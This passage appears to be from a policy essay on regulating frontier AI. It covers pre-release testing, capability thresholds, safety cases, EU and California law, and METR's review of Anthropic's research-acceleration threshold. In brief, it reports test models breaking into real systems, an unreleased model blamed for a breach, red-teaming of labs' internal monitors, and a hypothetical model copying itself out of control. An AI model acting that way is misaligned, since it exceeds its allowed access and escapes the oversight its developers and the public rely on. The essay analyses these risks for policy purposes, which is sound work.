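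Protection from penalties is easier to justify for near misses than for deaths. A developer that promptly reports an escape in which nobody was hurt gives its competitors a chance to check their own tests, and that may be worth more than a fine. There is no case for leniency if the developer hides the escape or lets the same failure happen again after reporting it.

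## Regulating AI before harm has occurred

Anticipatory regulation requires developers to look for dangers in a model before it has hurt anyone, whereas near-miss reports reach other developers only after something has gone wrong. The main tools companies and governments have for this are tests before release, capability thresholds, safety cases and limits on acceptable risk.

### From a test to a decision

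A company that wants to know whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon cannot let anyone try, so testers measure something harmless that they believe is related. They might compare how well students carry out a safe laboratory procedure with the model's help and with only an internet search. Specialists also try to get around the model's refusals, because a determined user would. The testers then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about a real weapon.

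Some developers also let outsiders test their models before release. METR published summaries of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage AI risks, because a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it. The breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed mainly to an unreleased research model, supports that argument.

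Testing also becomes harder as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. If a model solves every task in a test, for example, testers know only that its ability is above the level of the hardest task.

Test results matter only if somebody has decided how to respond to them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, contains four such thresholds.

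| Threshold | What the models could do | Anthropic's main plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Filters on dangerous answers, access controls, rewards for finding ways round the filters |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
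| Sabotage by AI systems | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Published assessments of the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring |
| Automated research | Replace the company's research staff, or dramatically accelerate AI progress | Central logs of critical development work, ambitious security projects, outside review |

Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer needs a reason to believe that it is still safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are an anticipatory tool, but Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms in reaction to an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people in 1988.

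For a weaker model, the developer may only need to show through tests that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. When tests can no longer rule that out, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will work. It might claim that filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, that staff will notice the rest in time, and that thieves cannot steal the model's weights. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can reject the whole case if one essential claim fails.

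### How much risk to accept

A safety case cannot show that a model is safe enough until somebody has decided how much risk to accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, regards a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable for an individual. If the whole world accepted that level of risk from AI, it would be accepting about 8,000 expected deaths a year:

8 billion × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

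Suppose all the risk came from one kind of disaster, which would kill 80 million people. The limit would then allow one such disaster every 10,000 years. By the 3/n rule, confirming from experience that AI met this limit would take about 30,000 years. A developer would have to rely on arguments about how its safeguards work, and those arguments are rarely precise enough to distinguish an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000.

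Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Since February 2026 the company has instead committed to explaining in regular reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic thus moved from a limit that held whatever the benefits to weighing risks against benefits, which is roughly the reverse of the change that Vision Zero's founders made.

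The company's reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while less careful rivals continued, those rivals would determine how fast the technology advanced, and the world might be less safe. A road authority does not have this problem, because it has no competitors building more dangerous roads.

### Duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

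The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks and protect the model against theft. The voluntary code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. A developer that signs it must decide in advance how much risk it would accept, and must not release a model that exceeds that level.

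California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earns more than $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside evaluators and plans for responding to serious incidents. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

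| | EU AI Act and code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The developer, subject to the Commission's scrutiny | The developer |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The developer, which must justify it | The developer, through its own thresholds |
| Government approval before release | Not required | Not required |
| Main penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

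American car makers also certify their own products, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes the test. Under both of these AI laws, the developer largely writes its own test. Legislators had some reason for this, since they could not have specified a good test for models that did not yet exist. But a developer can set itself a lenient threshold and still fully comply with SB 53.

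### American federal practice in 2026

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

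Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. That seems right, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will not treat a request for early access as optional.

The government acted much faster than the vehicle safety agency, which took 15 years and several lawsuits to get passive restraints into cars. But that agency had to publish its reasons and defend them in court. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. Without a published standard, developers cannot know in advance which models the government will stop, and outsiders cannot tell whether the withdrawal prevented any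 harm.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Even a carefully worded rule can be difficult to apply, as with the threshold that Anthropic said it had met in November 2026. Under its policy, the company would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically, probably because AI was doing more of the research.

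For the second case, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate. It must compare the new rate with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must plausibly lead to further acceleration.

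Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. The policy gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of the software both grow threefold. Together they make an effective gain of nine times, so a year at double the rate would bring:

9 × 9 = 81 times

Doubling researchers' speed would not double overall AI progress, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing power matter about equally in improving software, so labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four- to ninefold. Because good ideas also become harder to find, she estimates that the increase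 needed today is about tenfold. Each step depends on a simple model, so the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, about twelvefold, though in informal Slack polls. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

### What METR found

METR studied Anthropic's progress from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

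Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. The table gives the estimated rate as a multiple of the rate in that earlier period.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would be surprising |
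| Index, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5–2.8 |
| Index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1–2.9 |
| Index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

These figures are consistent with a rate above or below the threshold. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI would have added 0.8 and other causes 0.2. A share that large meets the policy's second condition, which requires only that automation plausibly made a substantial contribution.

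Anthropic's view changed over the autumn. In the public version of its August report, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. A private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

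The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters very little for safety, but it determined whether the public heard that Anthropic was below the line. Flemish officials had the same difficulty when they listed junctions with 15 points as black spots and left out those with 14. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

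On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, in a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that the model did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the filing concerned the direction of the company's research and the document concerned a single model.

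An anticipatory regime is meant to act on expectations. If the policy had required observed acceleration, Anthropic could have waited for several more models before acting, much as the American vehicle agency waited until most new cars had stability control. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than an observation, and a company with a reason to delay could lower its forecast of acceleration.

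Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. It planned stronger security, closer monitoring of its own development work and outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. One promise to delay development applies when the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have an equally capable model. Rivals were close in November, so that promise would probably have had little effect.

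### Who could check

Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer make the final decision on each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report afterwards. They need to approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks competitors already create. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted version, and any of them can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously.

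METR could examine much of the evidence but not all. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR published its findings five days before Anthropic announced its decision, so it had assessed the evidence for acceleration but not the announcement.

The public could check very little. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason for a company worried about AI progress, but a company protecting its trade secrets would say the same. METR could say where the redactions were and whether they mattered to its conclusions.

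A regulator with access to the evidence could check it without publishing it. The European Commission can demand such access if it has grounds to investigate, but SB 53 gives California no routine right to inspect a developer's evidence. Anthropic has since said, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Because Anthropic would be granting this access voluntarily, it could also withdraw it.

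### What the Safe System principles would mean for AI

Anthropic's thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. Safe System engineers begin with the harm and work back through everything that could cause or prevent it. System safety engineering applies the same approach to software. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, defines it as managing hazards, from identifying them to eliminating or controlling them through analysis, design and management.

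Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applies her work to AI. He argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them, and that nobody can build it into a model alone. For example, a program that detects sepsis may meet its accuracy target and still endanger patients if it gives so many warnings that nurses begin to ignore them. Testing the program outside the hospital would miss this danger.

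Road designers assume that drivers will make mistakes. An AI designer should likewise assume that users will give careless instructions, models will misunderstand instructions, and developers will make mistakes. Anthropic's staff mistakenly told models that they had no internet access, and the models broke into real systems. A designer who expected that mistake would have disconnected the test computers from the internet, so that the models could not reach real systems even if the instructions were wrong. Dobbe argues that developers should not call harm unintended when it results from a malfunction they can foresee.

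**Keep the harm below a tolerable limit.** A road engineer does this mainly by limiting speed. For an AI agent, the designer can limit permissions. Suppose a company lets an agent pay bills of up to €500 without human approval, and no more than €5,000 a day. However badly the agent reasons, it can lose at most €5,000 a day. But if 1,000 companies use the same agent and it takes two days to notice a shared fault, the total could reach:

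1,000 × €5,000 × 2 = €10 million

A limit for each agent is therefore not enough when all the agents can fail together. The supplier would also need a way to stop them all at once.

Staged release limits harm by limiting the number of people exposed. If a flaw seriously harms one user in 50,000, releasing a product to 100 million people at once would harm about 2,000. Releasing it first to one million would harm about 20, and the developer could fix the flaw before releasing it more widely. This works for frequent harms that appear quickly. It offers little protection against a person who needs only one answer to complete a weapon. A developer that has published a model's weights also cannot take them back after the first stage.

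**Layer the protections.** A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add a separate filter and have staff watch for suspicious use. If each layer misses one request in ten and the layers fail independently, one dangerous request in 1,000 gets through:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If every disguise that gets past the model also gets past the filter, the rate rises to one in 100. This is likely when both are AI models trained on similar data. Even the human layer may depend on AI, since staff increasingly use models to monitor other models. In 2026 METR's researchers spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another three weeks on OpenAI's. METR reports that they found new weaknesses at both companies. Protection outside the model, such as a DNA manufacturer's check on orders, is more likely to fail independently.

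AI regulation should hold the designer responsible, as Sweden's road safety policy does. In Sweden, if road users fail to follow the rules, designers have to find a new solution. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer could not defend a foreseeable harm by pointing to a warning in its terms of use. The EU's duties on developers partly achieve this. Dobbe's argument implies that the hospital that installs the sepsis program is also a system designer, because it decides how many patients each nurse watches and what happens after a warning. A law that regulated only the model's developer would not cover those decisions.

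### Where roads and AI differ

Road designers know roughly what force a human body can take, and the body does not change from one year to the next. AI developers have no known equivalent of injury tolerance. They can count the computing operations used in training, which is why legislators chose that measure, but the count is only loosely related to harm. It also goes out of date. If software became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using a tenth as many after about two years:

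log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The new model would be as capable as the old one but could fall outside California's law. The thresholds that describe abilities avoid this problem, but they depend on phrases that people can interpret differently, such as "significantly help" and "strong argument". A permission limit is most like a speed limit, because a designer can state it as an amount of money or a number of actions. It works only for harms that pass through something the designer controls.

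AI systems also change within months. An American standard for heavy vehicles took three years to write and could then remain useful for decades. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A safety case for one model may not hold for the next, particularly if it relied on the first model being unable to do something. Regulators would need to reopen the case whenever a developer gave a model important new abilities or permissions, even if the developer used the model only inside the company.

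Hostile users may be the most important difference between road safety and AI safety. A median barrier works equally well whether or not drivers know how it was built, but attackers can study an AI filter and keep trying until they get past it. A thousand safe trials by ordinary users therefore reveal little about whether the filter will stop an attacker. Most road deaths are accidents, so road engineers could achieve a great deal without considering attackers, although cities have put up bollards to stop drivers who intend to kill. For biological weapons, deliberate misuse is the main concern, so AI developers cannot ignore attackers.

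These differences weaken some Safe System methods more than others. Narrow permissions and independent layers don't require a precise measure of tolerable harm, and both can work against an attacker. The method engineers use to derive speed limits would be much less useful, because it depends on a stable relationship between a measurable quantity and injury.

### Protection against the wrong danger

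Regulators who act before harm occurs may guard against the wrong thing. The AI policies now in force concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, while the deaths of Character.AI users involved ordinary conversation. Dobbe criticised the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in 2025, for listing risks without considering how its writers had chosen them or what they might have missed.

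Legislators can reply that different laws deal with different harms, but California passed its separate law on companion chatbots only after the deaths. A regulator could reduce the problem by asking the people who use a system or suffer from it what could go wrong, and by favouring measures that help with many dangers. Logs, narrow permissions and the ability to switch off an agent would help with failures that nobody has listed, while a filter trained to recognise dangerous biology would not.

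Regulators with no record to learn from will inevitably misdirect some effort. The Swedes who wrote rules for safe street layouts in 1970 erred more by having no plan to find out whether the rules worked than by acting early.

### Costs and large firms

Safety tests cost a large developer about as much as a small one. A $5 million testing programme would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year, and 10% for one earning $50 million. Critics therefore worry that regulation will protect the largest companies from competition. Those companies can also afford to help write the rules.

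SB 53 addresses this by reserving its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But a small company or a university, though exempt from those duties, can also build something dangerous. Few of the biological AI tools in the survey described earlier had any safeguards. A better rule would base duties on what a tool can do, with publicly funded tests for developers who could not pay for their own.

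Discretion may favour large firms more than fixed duties do. When officials can stop a release without publishing a standard, as the US government did in June, a company benefits from lawyers and good contacts in Washington. Users also lose out while a model is unavailable. Anthropic's customers lost access for less than three weeks, but users would lose far more from a repeated or indefinite delay, and justifying one would require stronger evidence than the public has seen.

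### Developers as their own judges

A developer that decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold has money at stake in the decision. Hauer's rule for road safety is that the people who carry out a measure should not evaluate it. The rule applies more strongly to AI developers because they compete for customers and investors.

The evidence from Anthropic supports the concern but does not show bad faith. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on risks from automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and had neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's later review shows that the public report in August was more definite than the private one.

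Developers reply that outsiders lack the knowledge to judge. That was partly true at first, but METR's reviews show that a small outside team with access can find serious faults in a few weeks. The terms of access are the bigger problem. Anthropic chooses its reviewers and can redact non-public information from what they publish, though the reviewers reach their own conclusions. Other developers don't have to invite any reviewers.

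A company can also drop its voluntary thresholds whenever it wants. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, partly because competitors were "blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic asks whether Anthropic had broken promises it had benefited from. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change within the company, thought such specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious goals would work better.

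If Karnofsky is right that one company's pause would achieve little, that is a good argument for a rule that binds every developer. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is adequate. Britain's approval scheme for driverless cars works this way, although its examiners can compare a car with a careful human driver, and no similar standard exists for a frontier model.

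### When prevention fails

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers write their policies on the assumption that prevention will succeed. The policies cover tests, thresholds and restrictions in detail, but contain little about how companies, cloud providers, hospitals and governments would act together after a serious failure. The paper gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself further. In that case, perhaps nobody would know how dangerous the copy was or who should act first.

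Even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail if there are enough attempts to get past it. A safeguard that works 99% of the time against independent attacks will fail at least once in 100 attacks with a probability of:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Mengesha compares AI with fields that plan for failure. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks quickly, and the nuclear industry has a common scale for describing accidents. With these arrangements in place, officials don't have to agree during an emergency on what to report or what the terms mean. He argues that AI lacks similar preparation because a developer would bear much of the cost while everyone would benefit, so each developer has a reason to leave it to others.

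He proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and each developer, cloud provider and government agency would file its triggers for acting, its planned actions and the resources it had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expected the other to shut down an escaped model. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts. Some might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their triggers were met.

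The criticism is fair, though it now applies to some developers and laws less than others. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the response to serious incidents, and the EU's code sets deadlines for reporting them, but neither requires companies to rehearse a response together. The registry would cost little compared with a delay to a major model, and it might be useful even if the panel chose the wrong scenarios, since the same people would need to reach one another in most emergencies. Attackers could learn from the plans, so the authority would have to keep many of them confidential.

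The bond would be harder to make work. Somebody would have to decide whether the condition for acting had been met, and people can argue about that for a long time when an estimate is close to the limit, as with Anthropic's threshold, where the estimate is 1.97 and the limit is 2. Clear physical events, such as the discovery of a stolen copy of a model's weights, would make better conditions than estimates of capability.

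Mengesha accepts that prevention is still the most valuable way to address existential risks, because a response plan is useless if nobody is left to carry it out. For the much larger number of failures that society could survive, he argues that extra effort would now do more good if it went into preparing a response rather than into prevention.
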